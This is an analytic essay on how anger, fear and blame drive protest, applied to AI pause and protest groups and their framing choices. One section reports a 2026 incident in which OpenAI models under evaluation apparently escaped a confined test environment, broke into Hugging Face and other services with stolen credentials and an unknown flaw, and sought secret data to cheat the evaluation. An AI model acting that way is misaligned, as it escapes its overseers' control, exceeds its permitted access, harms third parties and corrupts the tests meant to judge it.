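Anger about one issue may also affect opinions on others. In an earlier experiment, just before the 2024 presidential election, Algan and colleagues showed the PG&E videos to a different group of Americans and asked about trade, immigration and inequality. These viewers became more hostile to free trade (0.19), more supportive of restricting immigration (0.22) and more supportive of redistribution (0.35). These changes were partly due to the questions, one of which asked what about trade with countries such as China made people "really angry and revolted". Still, a campaign that made people angry at AI companies might change their opinions on issues on which it takes no position.

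### Costly action

The best-known evidence that anger gets people to act comes from *Election night's alright for fighting* (2011), by the political scientist Nicholas Valentino and colleagues. Participants wrote about something from the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic. They then answered questions about five activities: wearing a campaign button, volunteering, attending a rally, talking to other people and giving money. According to the University of Michigan's press release, *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows* (2011), anger raised participation in each by nearly a third, while anxiety and enthusiasm did not raise it. Voting was not one of the five activities, despite the press release's title.

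Valentino and colleagues found a similar pattern in national surveys. In 2008, Americans who were angrier about how things were going in the country took part in politics more. Using election surveys from 1980 to 2004, the researchers separated activities that take little effort, such as wearing a button, from those that take more, such as attending a rally. Angrier people did more of both, especially if they had the skills and resources to take part. Phillips and Plutzer cite this study among those linking fear mainly to participation that takes less effort.

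If the same is true of AI, a warning might be enough to get people to sign a petition, but the pause groups would need anger to draw a large crowd to a protest. Much of this evidence, however, comes from people's reports of their own behaviour. When Phillips and Plutzer checked such reports against official records, the advantage of anger largely disappeared.

The researchers ran four surveys of 1,000 Americans each between August 2017 and September 2018. Participants named something that made them angry and something that worried them about the country's future, and rated how strongly they felt about each. The researchers then used voter files to check whether participants had voted in the 2016 and 2018 elections. They could match about 60 per cent of the sample, and their main analysis covered 2,027 people.

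Among people with similar backgrounds and voting histories, those who were extremely worried had about 2.1 times the odds of voting in 2018 as those who were not worried at all. The corresponding figure for anger was about 1.6, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). An analysis of the 2016 election, using different questions and another sample, also found no significant effect of anger, while the effect of fear was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

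The two estimates in the main analysis did not differ significantly, so they don't show that worry works better than anger. But this result is evidence against the idea that fear keeps people from voting. It also helps explain why earlier researchers found a much stronger link with anger. When Phillips and Plutzer used self-reported voting, the apparent effect of anger was two to three times as large.

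Phillips and Plutzer studied 276 people who did not vote in 2018 and found that the angrier ones were more likely to claim they had. Among those who had also missed the 2016 election, the predicted chance of a false claim was 23 per cent at a middling level of anger and 36 per cent at the highest. Between the same levels of worry, it rose from 26 to 32 per cent, which was not significant. An activist group that asks its supporters how they feel and what they have done could easily overestimate how much anger moves them to act.

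What people were angry about seemed to matter too. The researchers asked half the participants what made them angry in American politics, and the other half what made them angry in the news. Among those asked about politics, people at the highest level of anger were 7 percentage points more likely to vote than people at a middling level. Among those asked about the news, the difference was at most 1 point. The difference between the two groups' results was not statistically significant, so this is only suggestive. But it makes sense that someone who is furious about a murder on the local news has no particular reason to vote. Likewise, a parent who is angry about what a chatbot told their child may not act politically until they see it as something politicians allowed.

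There was also weak evidence that the two emotions move different people. Among those who had been asked about politics and had not voted in 2016, the highest level of worry was associated with a 9-point rise in the chance of voting, compared with 3 points for anger. Neither result was statistically significant, since there were only 143 such people. But affective intelligence theory predicts this difference, because according to the theory anger sustains habits and fear disrupts them. If the theory also applies to protest, accusations would help PauseAI keep its members active, and warnings would help it recruit people who have never protested.

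The timing of elections makes voting a poor substitute for protest in studies of anger. People can join a protest while they are still angry, but they may have to wait months to vote. Phillips and Plutzer surveyed some of their participants more than a year before the election. Anger that fades within a day might not affect a vote that far off, but it could still bring people to a demonstration that evening.

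Field experiments give better evidence that anger can change what people do, although they have not compared it with fear. In *Field Experiments Invoking Gloating Villains to Increase Voter Participation*, Huber, Gerber and colleagues (2025) sent people in Mississippi and Florida messages saying that a villain from the opposing party would be happy if they did not vote. The messages provoked anger more than other emotions and raised turnout by 1.7 percentage points. The pause groups could similarly tell supporters that an AI company's lobbyists would be delighted if nobody came to a hearing. They would not have an existing party rivalry to draw on, though, and that rivalry may be why the villain made people so angry.

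*The dual-pathway model of collective action* describes three experiments in China on protest over higher school fees and dirty cafeterias. The researchers varied how fair the procedures were, how angry people were and how strongly they believed their group could bring about change (group efficacy). Anger and group efficacy each predicted intentions to protest independently of the other. This supports the view that anger is a cause of protest and doesn't just accompany it, but it leaves open whether fear would have had as strong an effect.

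Several climate studies have found that neither emotion led to action. In the British survey, none of the ten emotions predicted what people did about climate change, though fear predicted their support for policies. Gradidge and colleagues also cite a test of 11 psychological interventions on 59,440 people in many countries. Causing negative emotions was one of the few that had any impact, but it was small and did not extend to actual behaviour.

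### Whether fear and anger work together

Campaigners can use both fear and anger. People might need fear to see that a danger is worth their time, and anger to know whom to confront about it. On this view, a leaflet that only frightens readers leaves them with nobody to pressure, and an accusation against a company seems minor unless readers also fear what the company is doing.

The wildfire experiment fits this idea fairly well. The anger video showed the fire and its victims as well as the company at fault, so it combined danger and blame. The anger message was the more successful one, and it made viewers 1.29 standard deviations angrier and 0.51 more afraid than people who watched nothing. The fear videos raised fear by 1.18 and anger by 0.55.

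Algan and colleagues did not include a group that learned about the company's negligence without seeing anyone in danger, so their results do not establish whether the combination matters. If viewers in such a group changed their minds just as much, the frightening material would be unnecessary.

Phillips and Plutzer measured both emotions in the same people. About 78 per cent of participants were very or extremely angry about something, and 75 per cent were very or extremely worried. Among those asked about politics, anger and worry each predicted voting even after controlling for the other. Someone who was both angry and worried was therefore more likely to vote than someone who was only one of these, which is evidence that the effects add up. The study does not show the stronger claim that fear makes anger more powerful.

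Anger and fear may lead people to act in opposite ways. *Power and threat in intergroup conflict* (2010) found that powerless groups felt more threatened than powerful ones, and so felt more anger and more fear. Fear made them want to avoid a group that threatened them physically. When the other group threatened valuable resources, anger made them want to confront it, provided they identified strongly with their own group.

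An illustrator who loses work to an image generator faces a threat to resources, so anger should lead to confrontation. Extinction is a physical threat, and the natural response would be avoidance. But nobody can move away from a danger to the whole planet, so the only way to avoid it may be to stop thinking about it, which would defeat the purpose of a leaflet about the risk. Some psychologists also distinguish fear of a present danger from angst about whether one's group will exist in the future. Worry about extinction from AI is closer to this angst, which most of the studies comparing fear with anger did not measure.

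How capable people feel also affects whether a threat makes them angry or afraid. *Efficacy emotions and the habit of participation* (2009) used a panel of Americans interviewed between 1990 and 1992. People with more confidence in their own ability to take part in politics (internal efficacy) participated more, partly because they responded to threatening policies with anger. Fear did not play the same role. The pattern appeared mainly among younger citizens, who were still forming the habit of taking part.

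In *Intergroup emotions and collective action*, Miller similarly found that anger on behalf of a group and a sense of the group's strength helped explain why some kinds of people are more inclined to collective action than others. In Pacific Standard's *Anger, Politics and the Wisdom of Uncertainty*, the political scientist Ted Brader, who worked with Valentino on the 2011 study, called anger "powerfully mobilizing". The article adds that fear predominates when people feel they have no control over the situation, as appraisal theory would predict.

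So an activist cannot produce useful anger just by naming a culprit. If readers believe that nobody can influence OpenAI, telling them its executives are reckless may only frighten them more. The message would also have to give them something they could do and some reason to think it might work. *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (Feldman and Hart, 2015) made this kind of comparison with a national sample. Some participants read only about the harmful effects of climate change, while others read messages about the power of political action. The study measured hope, fear and anger as possible ways the messages could affect political participation. Including hope was sensible because a message about what people can achieve may work by making them hopeful, which a study of only anger and fear would miss.

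### Whether people act because they are angry

Most studies of real participation measure anger that people already feel, so, as in the research on SIMCA, people may be angry because they acted. Phillips and Plutzer describe how voting can make people feel more involved in political conflict, and therefore angrier or more enthusiastic. When they left out whether people had voted in the previous election, they overestimated the effects of anger and enthusiasm and could easily have missed the effect of worry. Earlier studies that did not account for past behaviour may have made the same mistake. The problem could be worse for protest, because there are no official records of who took part, as there are for voting.

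Taking part can also change the beliefs that make anger useful. In the panel from the early 1990s, people who had participated successfully became more confident in their political abilities, which made it easier to respond to the next threat with anger. Anger, confidence and activity might therefore have grown together in an activist with ten years' experience, with none of them coming first. Becker and Tausch argue that researchers have paid too little attention to such processes because they have concentrated on models that predict who will act.

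Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who is made angry. But they usually measure only what people say they would do, and they ask within minutes, while the emotion is fresh and agreeing takes no effort. Panel studies such as Phillips and Plutzer's follow real behaviour over months but cannot fully rule out other explanations. Huber and colleagues combined random assignment with real behaviour, but they studied voting and had no frightening message for comparison. None of these studies made some people angry and others afraid about the same danger and then recorded who turned up to protest.

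## How a risk becomes someone's wrongdoing

The wildfire video that made Americans angry named an electricity company and described what it had failed to do. Nobody can make a video like that about an AI catastrophe, because one hasn't happened. A campaigner who wants people to be angry about the risk of one has to argue first that somebody is already doing wrong.

Sociologists call this framing. A frame is a set of beliefs that picks out certain facts and gives them meaning, so that people see a problem and a reason to act on it.

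### What a frame has to do

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews the research on framing, much of which builds on Benford and Snow's own division of framing into three tasks. The first is diagnosis, which means saying what is wrong and who is to blame. The second is proposing a remedy, including some idea of how to bring it about. The third is calling people to act, since many who accept the diagnosis and the remedy will still not take part. For a pause group, the diagnosis might be that companies are building machines they cannot control, the remedy a halt until they can, and the call to action an invitation to march.

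These tasks correspond roughly to the causes of protest in SIMCA. A diagnosis that blames someone gives people a reason for anger, and a believable remedy supports group efficacy. The call to act appeals to identity or moral obligation.

More specific frames seem to work better. In a 2000 study, the sociologists Daniel Cress and David Snow compared fifteen organisations of homeless people and found that a clear diagnosis and remedy mattered most to whether a group got what it wanted. A group had a clear frame if it complained about conditions in shelters and asked the people running them to make changes, and an unclear one if it complained of "homelessness" and blamed "the government".

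This advice is awkward for the pause groups. They could complain about something as specific as a shelter, such as a company's failure to contain an AI system during a test. But the company could then fix that failure and keep building more powerful systems, which is what the groups object to.

*Talking Politics* (Gamson, 1992) divides frames into injustice, agency and identity. An injustice frame presents a problem as a wrong that identifiable people do to others. Agency is the sense that people can change their situation, and identity is a "we" with an opposing "they". Polletta and Chen (2011) similarly say that a successful frame has, among other features, a clear "we" who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible for it.

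Gamson thought the choice of target largely decides whether an injustice frame works. *Emotion and Blame in Collective Action* (Commercio, 2009) quotes his view that vague and abstract sources of unfairness "diffuse indignation and make it seem foolish". People who blame impersonal forces learn to put up with their situation. If they blame the selfish acts of particular people, they will almost certainly be angry, even if they have picked the wrong people. Blaming particular people carries the opposite danger, because anger at one person can distract a movement from the institutions that would make the next person in the job behave the same way.

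"Capitalism" and "technological progress" are probably too abstract to make anyone protest outside an office. A chief executive is a concrete enough target, but if that executive resigned, the company would appoint another and the AI race would continue.

### Evidence that naming a culprit matters

The best-known test of this idea comes from Russia in the 1990s, when employers and the state stopped paying millions of workers on time. At the peak of the crisis, workers were owed about $10 billion, and late pay affected about 70 per cent of the workforce, according to the publisher's summary of *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (Javeline, 2003). Yet few people protested. *Why Don't Russians Rebel?* (RFE/RL, 1999) reported American government polls which found that 7 per cent of Russians had joined a political rally or demonstration and 4 per cent had gone on strike.

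In a 1998 national survey of 2,026 adults, Russians who blamed specific culprits, or specific people who could solve the problem, protested more than those who did not (Javeline 2003, *The Role of Blame in Collective Action*). Activists had more effect on people whose blame was vague, presumably because the others already knew whom they wanted to confront.

The causes of the unpaid wages were complicated. Firms could not pay workers because the government had not paid the firms, and the government was short of money because firms had not paid their taxes. Workers could also blame managers, local officials, parliament, the president or foreign lenders. Javeline argues that this kind of confusion makes protest harder. People have to spend time finding out who is responsible, and they risk confronting someone who is innocent or has no money. They cannot judge whether a protest is worth the trouble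 until they know whom it is against. Someone who has settled on one culprit avoids most of these difficulties, even if the choice is wrong.

This explanation differs from Gamson's because it concerns what people risk or lose by acting and does not require anyone to be angrier. It also adds to the earlier account of efficacy. Hardly any Russians thought protest would work, so confidence in success could not explain why some protested and most did not.

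People who had protested were more likely to name a culprit partly because they had protested, perhaps after hearing speeches about who was to blame. This weakens the survey as evidence that blaming someone leads people to protest. A named culprit helps but evidently isn't necessary, since some of the largest protests over unpaid wages had official slogans that accused nobody, such as a demand for "the full payment of wages".

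Commercio compared two countries instead of individuals. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russians in Latvia and Kyrgyzstan became minorities in states that favoured the majority. In Kyrgyzstan they resented informal hiring practices, for which no single person or agency was responsible, and their organisations worked politely with the government. In Latvia they resented laws on citizenship, language and schools, and could blame the government that passed them. A rule requiring 60 per cent of teaching in minority schools to be in Latvian set off protests that lasted from May 2003 to September 2004, but the government did not give in. Two countries can differ in many ways besides how easy it is to assign blame, so the comparison illustrates Javeline's argument more than it tests it.

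*Blame and contention* (Giugni and Grasso, 2017) analysed a larger survey, of 17,667 people in nine European countries in 2015, after the financial crisis. About 48 per cent named the national government as most responsible for their country's economic difficulties. Other things being equal, their odds of intending to vote against the governing parties were about 1.8 times those of other respondents. But they were no more likely than others to have attended public meetings, demonstrated or gone on strike.

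This contradicts Javeline less than it seems to, because many of the people who did not blame the government still blamed a specific culprit. They could choose banks, the European Union, trade unions or migrants. The study therefore shows that blaming the government in particular did not lead people to protest.

It also found that dissatisfaction with how the government was handling unemployment predicted attending meetings and demonstrations, though the effect was much smaller than for voting. This dissatisfaction had more effect than blame for causing unemployment. Javeline likewise counted people who could name a problem-solver along with those who could name a culprit. A movement that finds it hard to prove who created the danger from AI could still accuse a government of neglecting it.

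### What blame requires

People generally blame someone for a harm only if they believe that the person caused it, that the person knew or should have known about the danger, that the person could have acted differently, and that somebody was wronged. PG&E's fire met all four conditions. An AI catastrophe would meet some of them much more easily than others.

Wrongdoing requires an agent, but if an AI system caused a catastrophe, many people would have contributed to it. Researchers would have designed the system, executives approved it, investors funded it, suppliers provided chips and electricity, and legislators allowed the work to continue. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Each contributor can truthfully say that the project would have gone ahead without them. The wage crisis presents the same problem, but in the AI case the system itself might also look like the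 culprit.

**Knowledge** is the easiest condition to meet. Most companies accused of endangering the public have denied that the danger exists, but leaders of the main AI companies have warned about the danger of AI. An executive who has said in public that AI could be catastrophic cannot later plead ignorance. Knowing that something might happen is weaker than knowing that it will, but it was enough to make readers in the Berlin experiment angry at the bank employee.

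A company always has the alternative of not building a more powerful system. Its leaders may reply that a rival would then build it, leaving the public in just as much danger. Whether this reply excuses the company is the hardest question in the case for blame.

The catastrophe that the pause groups fear has not killed anyone, so a campaign has no victim to show on a poster. One answer is that imposing a serious risk on people wrongs them even if no harm follows. Most people think this about drunk drivers who get home safely. The Berlin readers seem to have judged the bank employee in the same way, but they could be angry on behalf of a particular couple, whereas the victims of extinction would be everyone. The complaint that companies are acting "without asking" helps here because it describes a wrong to people alive now.

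The other solution is to point to harms that have already happened. These have real victims but are usually much smaller than extinction, so the campaigner has to explain how a chatbot's bad advice or a security breach relates to human extinction.

### The race as an excuse and as an accusation

When companies say that competition forces their pace, they are claiming to have no alternative. The excuse has some merit. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent while three companies race, 9 per cent if one of them stops, and 1 per cent if all three stop. A company that stops alone gives up its business to reduce the danger by one percentage point. If it is the most careful of the three, stopping might even increase the danger.

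However, the same figures can support an accusation. Together the companies could remove nine points of risk, and each is helping to keep that risk in place. A driver in a street race cannot excuse speeding by pointing out that the others were speeding too, especially if nobody forced the driver to enter.

The excuse is weaker if a company helped start the race, moves faster than it must to keep up, or lobbies against rules that would slow everyone down. A company that entered late, publicly asked for binding limits and offered to let outsiders check its compliance would have a much better case.

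This argument fits the demand that each company promise to pause if every other major developer does too. In the example, a company that makes the promise loses nothing if its rivals refuse, because it can keep racing. If its rivals all promise too, the danger falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A company that sincerely believes its excuse, that it cannot safely stop alone, should therefore be willing to promise, and campaigners can blame it for refusing even if they accept that excuse.

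The companies have two reasonable replies. The first is that a rival might promise and then continue in secret, so a company can make the pledge without putting itself at a disadvantage only if someone can verify that its rivals comply. This is an argument for working on verification. The second is that a promise that depends on every competitor, including those in China, may never take effect. In that case, making it is weak evidence of a company's intentions, which suggests that campaigners should not forgive a company too much for signing.

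Activists can also blame the race itself, which is arguably the most accurate choice. But a race is an impersonal force, and Gamson argued that people who blame impersonal forces tend to resign themselves to their situation. An experiment in South Africa suggests that this depends on how powerful people feel. Pellicer and colleagues (2020) found that respondents who were made to feel more effective tended to support protests with broader aims, because they blamed their problems on more systemic causes. Experienced activists may therefore be able to stay angry at a system, while newcomers who feel powerless may need a company to be angry at. A government is a useful compromise because it is a definite target and could end the race for everyone.

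### One incident told three ways

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people in political disputes compete to explain harms in ways that suit them. Those who want action try to show that human choices caused a harm, while those who might be blamed try to show that it was bad luck. Stone sorted the explanations by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. In an accident, neither is true. In inadvertent causation, which includes carelessness and neglect, people act on purpose but do not intend the harm. In intentional causation, they intend the harm too.

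In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models, detected an intruder in its systems and suspected an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The following week, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the company's account. OpenAI had been evaluating its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they found secret information that would help them cheat in the evaluation.

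The models had first broken out of a confined test environment and reached the internet. A week after its first statement, OpenAI said the agent had also got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

A campaigner could put these facts on a leaflet in at least three ways.

| Version | What the leaflet might read | What the campaigner would have to prove |
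|---|---|---|
| Accident | "An AI system escaped from a test and hacked another company." | That it happened, and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it |
| Negligence | "OpenAI let its AI escape from a test and hack another company." | That OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, that it left out a precaution a careful developer would have taken, and that the precaution would have prevented the attack |
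| Intent | "OpenAI used AI to attack another company." | That someone at OpenAI ordered the attack or wanted it to happen |

The accident version is close to how OpenAI described the event. The company called it "unprecedented" and said that its primary lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with advancing capabilities. That wording leaves out who is advancing the capabilities. This version can still frighten readers, perhaps more than the others, since it suggests that even the system's makers could not predict it, but it gives them nobody to be angry at.

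There is good evidence for part of the negligence version. The danger was foreseeable in general terms, because worries about AI and hacking had led President Trump to sign an order on vetting powerful models the month before. OpenAI also evidently thought the models needed confining, since it confined them. A missing precaution is harder to show, because a failed barrier does not prove that its builder was careless, particularly if the models got through it in a way that no expert expected. To justify the word "let" on the leaflet, a campaigner would need to know how the test environment reached the internet, who had checked it, and whether anyone had warned that it was inadequate.

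The evidence is against the claim that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face deliberately. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after working with OpenAI on the incident that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent on their part". The terrorism experiments described earlier suggest that an accusation of deliberate attack would make readers angriest, but it would also be the easiest for OpenAI to refute. Delangue's statement also weakens an injustice frame, because he leads the most obvious victim and did not talk as if it had suffered an injustice.

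Recklessness falls between negligence and intent, and means knowingly taking a serious risk. This is usually what activists mean when they say that companies are gambling with people's lives. The campaigner would have to show that people at OpenAI knew an escape was a real possibility and ran the test anyway, but not that anyone wanted the attack. Internal warnings would be strong evidence of that, as would a similar failure after July, because OpenAI could no longer call it unprecedented. In September, Deutscher (2026) reported a further case in *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*, but that case supports a charge of recklessness only if OpenAI had by then had time to learn from the first.

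Stone's fourth category, mechanical causation, fits the incident well. It covers cases where a person's will works through something that has no will of its own, such as a machine or a trained animal. OpenAI gave the agents a goal, and they pursued it by means the company had not chosen. The attack is OpenAI's act if people see the agents as tools, but it looks more like an escape if they see them as independent, as headlines about a "rogue" agent encourage them to do. Still, OpenAI could be responsible for the attack, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without having told the dog to bite.

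### Tobacco and genetically modified crops

Two earlier campaigns turned a risk into an accusation on a large scale, and the one about tobacco has better data. In 2000, an American foundation funded by a legal settlement with the tobacco industry launched "truth", a series of adverts for teenagers. Public health campaigns had usually warned that smoking kills, but these adverts accused cigarette companies of lying about it and of manipulating young people. In one, teenagers piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters.

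*Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) compared parts of the United States where the adverts had run more and less often. Smoking among school students fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002, and the study attributed about 22 per cent of that decline, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. This is a large effect for advertising. The estimate relies on statistical adjustments for other changes, such as rising cigarette prices.

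Research on antismoking adverts does not show that accusing the industry works better than warning about disease. *Evaluation of Antismoking Advertising Campaigns* (Goldman and Glantz, 1998) reviewed focus groups and concluded that adverts about the industry's manipulation were among the most effective, while those about long-term health effects did not work. But *Antismoking Advertisements for Youths* (Pechmann and Reibling, 2006), a randomised experiment with 1,725 Californian students, found that adverts showing young people with serious smoking-related diseases reduced most students' intentions to smoke. Those adverts also turned students against the industry, although they were about illness. People who see a vivid portrayal of a victim may look for someone to blame with little prompting.

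The comparison with AI is loose in two respects. The "truth" campaign asked teenagers not to smoke, which each of them could do alone, whereas a pause requires collective action. The campaign also based its accusation on internal documents that showed what tobacco companies had known and hidden. AI campaigners have no comparable archive from the AI companies, whose leaders have mostly discussed the danger openly.

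European protest against genetically modified (GM) crops is a closer parallel to AI activism because the feared harm was uncertain and in the future. American GM soya began to arrive in Europe in 1996, mixed with ordinary soya and mostly unlabelled. Activists accused the American company Monsanto and its competitors of forcing the new food on people for profit. By 1999, the large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. The protesters also got something very like a pause, as the European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until May 2004.

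Ordinary Europeans seem to have cared a good deal about who was responsible for genetically modified crops. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reported on 55 focus groups in five countries. Participants asked who had decided to develop the crops, who would benefit, and why nobody had told them or given them a choice before the food reached the shops. Reassurance about safety did not answer these questions. The pause groups make much the same complaint when they say that AI companies are acting "without asking."

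Accusations alone did not stop GM crops in Europe. The same companies sold the same seeds in the United States, where activists made similar charges with far less success. Europeans had just lived through the crisis over "mad cow disease", in which British ministers had wrongly assured them that beef was safe. The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), also stressed the structure of the food industry. A few supermarket chains sold most of the food, competed on reputation, and could drop GM ingredients at little cost. Protesters could therefore frighten the supermarkets instead of having to persuade Monsanto. AI companies also depend on other businesses, but a business that gave up a useful AI system might lose far more than a supermarket that changed its soya.

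The GM case also shows that activists can win a pause by framing a risk as an injustice, whether or not their fear is correct. Major scientific reviews have since found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Activists therefore can't take the success of such blame as a sign that they are right.

### Whether protesting against "AI" helps the companies

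A campaign can also go wrong by blaming the technology. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that protest against "AI" as a single thing benefits the companies that sell it. The term covers chatbots, surveillance cameras, small programs that help detect breast cancer, and imagined machines. Protesters' placards mix killer robots with statistics about water use. Luccioni and LaCroix think that when people talk about all of this as one increasingly independent force, they lose sight of the people who decide what to build and how to sell it.

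Luccioni and LaCroix describe fear of extinction from AI as a moral panic, sociologists' term for public outrage at a supposed threat that far exceeds the actual harm. Usually, politicians and newspapers turn people against a marginal group. Here, they argue, the industry's own leaders spread the alarm, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. The fear also draws attention away from pollution, lost work and the use of artists' work without permission, and it can justify expensive rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.

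Their example is the July incident. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of a machine, when people should have been asking ordinary questions about cybersecurity and corporate responsibility. This is a strong point, and it supports the version of the leaflet that describes negligence over the one that describes an accident. It also fits Gamson and Javeline's view that anger needs a definite target. By that standard, "OpenAI should have contained its agents" is a better diagnosis than "Stop AI".

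Their larger claim is less convincing. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether protests raise AI companies' value or distract the public from other harms. People worried about extinction and people worried about data centres have marched together in San Francisco, which is some evidence that one concern need not displace the other. A pause would also hurt the largest developers most, so it would be odd for them to encourage calls for one as marketing.

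Luccioni and LaCroix also treat talk of autonomous AI mainly as a way of avoiding responsibility. But a company can be negligent precisely because its agents can act independently. If the agents in this case had been less capable, the failure to contain them would have mattered less. Their paper describes the agents as having accessed the internet "to examine datasets hosted on Hugging Face", which is much milder than OpenAI's own account of stolen credentials and a newly discovered security flaw.

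The paper exposes a choice that activists tend to avoid. Campaigners can accuse executives of deceiving the public if they exaggerate the danger to attract investors, or of recklessness if they believe their own warnings and carry on. Either would make people angry, but campaigners cannot quote an executive's warning as proof that the executive knew of the danger and dismiss it as hype in the same leaflet.

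## Whom pause and protest groups blame

The groups that want AI development paused, stopped or regulated differ over whom to blame, if anyone. Several blame the AI race itself or a company taking part in it, while the newest American group describes a conflict between ordinary people and the executives of the whole industry.

Irreplaceable is a non-profit whose founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), it launched in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal AI laws.

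The table compares what six campaigns say in public. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion share a row because they organised a march together in December 2026. The entries for ControlAI and Stop the AI Race come mainly from news reports, and the others mainly from the groups' own statements. The last column is interpretive, because only Irreplaceable names the emotions it wants to express.

| Group | What is wrong | Who is at fault | Who is harmed | What should be done | Emotion invited |
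|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Companies are racing to build AI that nobody knows how to make safe | The race, and sometimes one company | Humanity | A global halt until AI is safe and under democratic control | Fear, with some anger |
| ControlAI | AI could cause human extinction | Nobody in particular | Humanity | Legislators acknowledge the risk and act on it | Concern |
| Stop AI | Companies are building AI that they know could kill everyone | OpenAI, its rivals and the US government | Everyone, and workers in particular | A permanent ban, with the companies disbanded | Fear and anger |
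| Stop the AI Race | Companies keep racing in spite of the danger | Company heads who will not promise to pause | The public | Each company promises to pause if the others do | Anger, with some hope |
| Irreplaceable | A few executives are deciding the future of AI | "Big tech CEOs" | "The people" | A national freeze and federal laws | Anxiety and anger |
| Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Big Tech controls AI undemocratically and is already doing harm | Big Tech and the government | Artists, communities and marginalised groups | Regulation, with the public deciding | Anger and ridicule |

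### Blaming the race

PauseAI mostly blames a situation rather than particular companies. Photographs in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* show protesters with a sign reading "If You Can't Steer Don't Race" and a wheel of fortune labelled "Wheel of P(doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe. The wheel's segments include "Everyone Dies", "Humans Obsolete" and "We're OK".

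Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, told the magazine Huck that AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has put her astrophysics degree on hold, and she cries about the danger a few times a week, "because obviously I love everyone". She has also handed out leaflets, given talks and helped to organise an emergency protest, although fear is supposed to make people avoid a threat. She believes there is still time to change course, which fits the earlier evidence that frightened people can be active if they think action might work. However, a magazine interviewing campaigners would not have found the people whom fear kept from campaigning.

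PauseAI's statement of values also leaves limited room for rage. It asks members to be friendly, open to criticism and "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often dismiss their concerns. PauseAI also encourages social gatherings, so that volunteers make friends and feel at home in the group. In SIMCA's terms, PauseAI is trying to build a shared identity directly rather than relying on anger to create one.

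Its British chapter took the same approach to the government on 21 November 2026, when it marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to call for an international treaty halting the training of the most advanced models. One marcher compared this to the worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Unlike a warning about extinction, the comparison gives people a reason to believe the campaign can succeed. But it also makes the movement's task look easier than it is, because manufacturers could replace those chemicals, whereas nobody has a safe substitute for a more powerful AI system.

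ControlAI has even less need for public anger, since it works by persuading legislators to sign a statement. A member of Parliament can sign a warning about extinction without accusing anyone, including their own party. The group does seek attention, and in 2023 it hired a blimp to fly over an international summit on AI safety. It also criticises people who share its worries. Transformer found that ControlAI devoted more than 500 words of its plan to attacking Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of AI safety work.

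### Accusing a company

PauseAI sometimes accuses individual companies. In June 2025 its supporters protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, over "broken promises". Google had signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The protesters said it had broken them by releasing a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before publishing a safety report on it.

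This charge avoids most of the difficulties of blaming someone for a catastrophe that has not happened. A passer-by who thinks talk of extinction is absurd can still agree that companies should keep their word. Google could not claim ignorance of a commitment it had signed, and it did not need its rivals' cooperation to publish a report. But Google could satisfy the complaint by publishing its reports on time and keep building more powerful models as fast as before.

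In a press release announcing a protest outside OpenAI's office in April 2025, Stop AI (2025) accused the company of "knowingly risking everyone's lives". The release was headed "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", so Stop AI seems to have wanted both to frighten people and to make them angry.

"Knowingly" makes this an accusation of recklessness. To support it, Stop AI quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", which is reasonable evidence that he knew of the danger. Altman has also suggested universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a remedy if AI takes most jobs. Stop AI predicted in the same release that he would keep the money and leave people to starve. It cited his remark that AI would probably end the world but would produce great companies in the meantime.

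That sounds like a dark joke, and it is little evidence of how anyone would run a system of payments. Stop AI had moved from accusations about what Altman knew to accusations about his character, for which it had much weaker evidence. Readers who find the second kind unfair may start to doubt the first.

PauseAI's demand also gives the accused companies something to gain by improving their conduct, while Stop AI's does not. PauseAI would let companies resume once they could show that their systems were safe. Stop AI argues that no experiment could prove that a machine smarter than all of humanity will stay safe for ever, so nobody should ever build one. Its longer proposal asks governments to destroy existing general-purpose models and disband any company that does nothing but develop them.

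The proposal contains a technical mistake that makes it stricter than Stop AI probably intended. It would first ban models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and later lower the limit to 10^12. Stop AI compares the lower limit to the power of Watson, an IBM computer that won a television quiz in 2011, but Watson's power is measured in operations per second, while the limit applies to the total number of operations. A modern smartphone can carry out 10^12 operations in about a second, so the rule would ban almost every neural network, including small ones that read handwriting.

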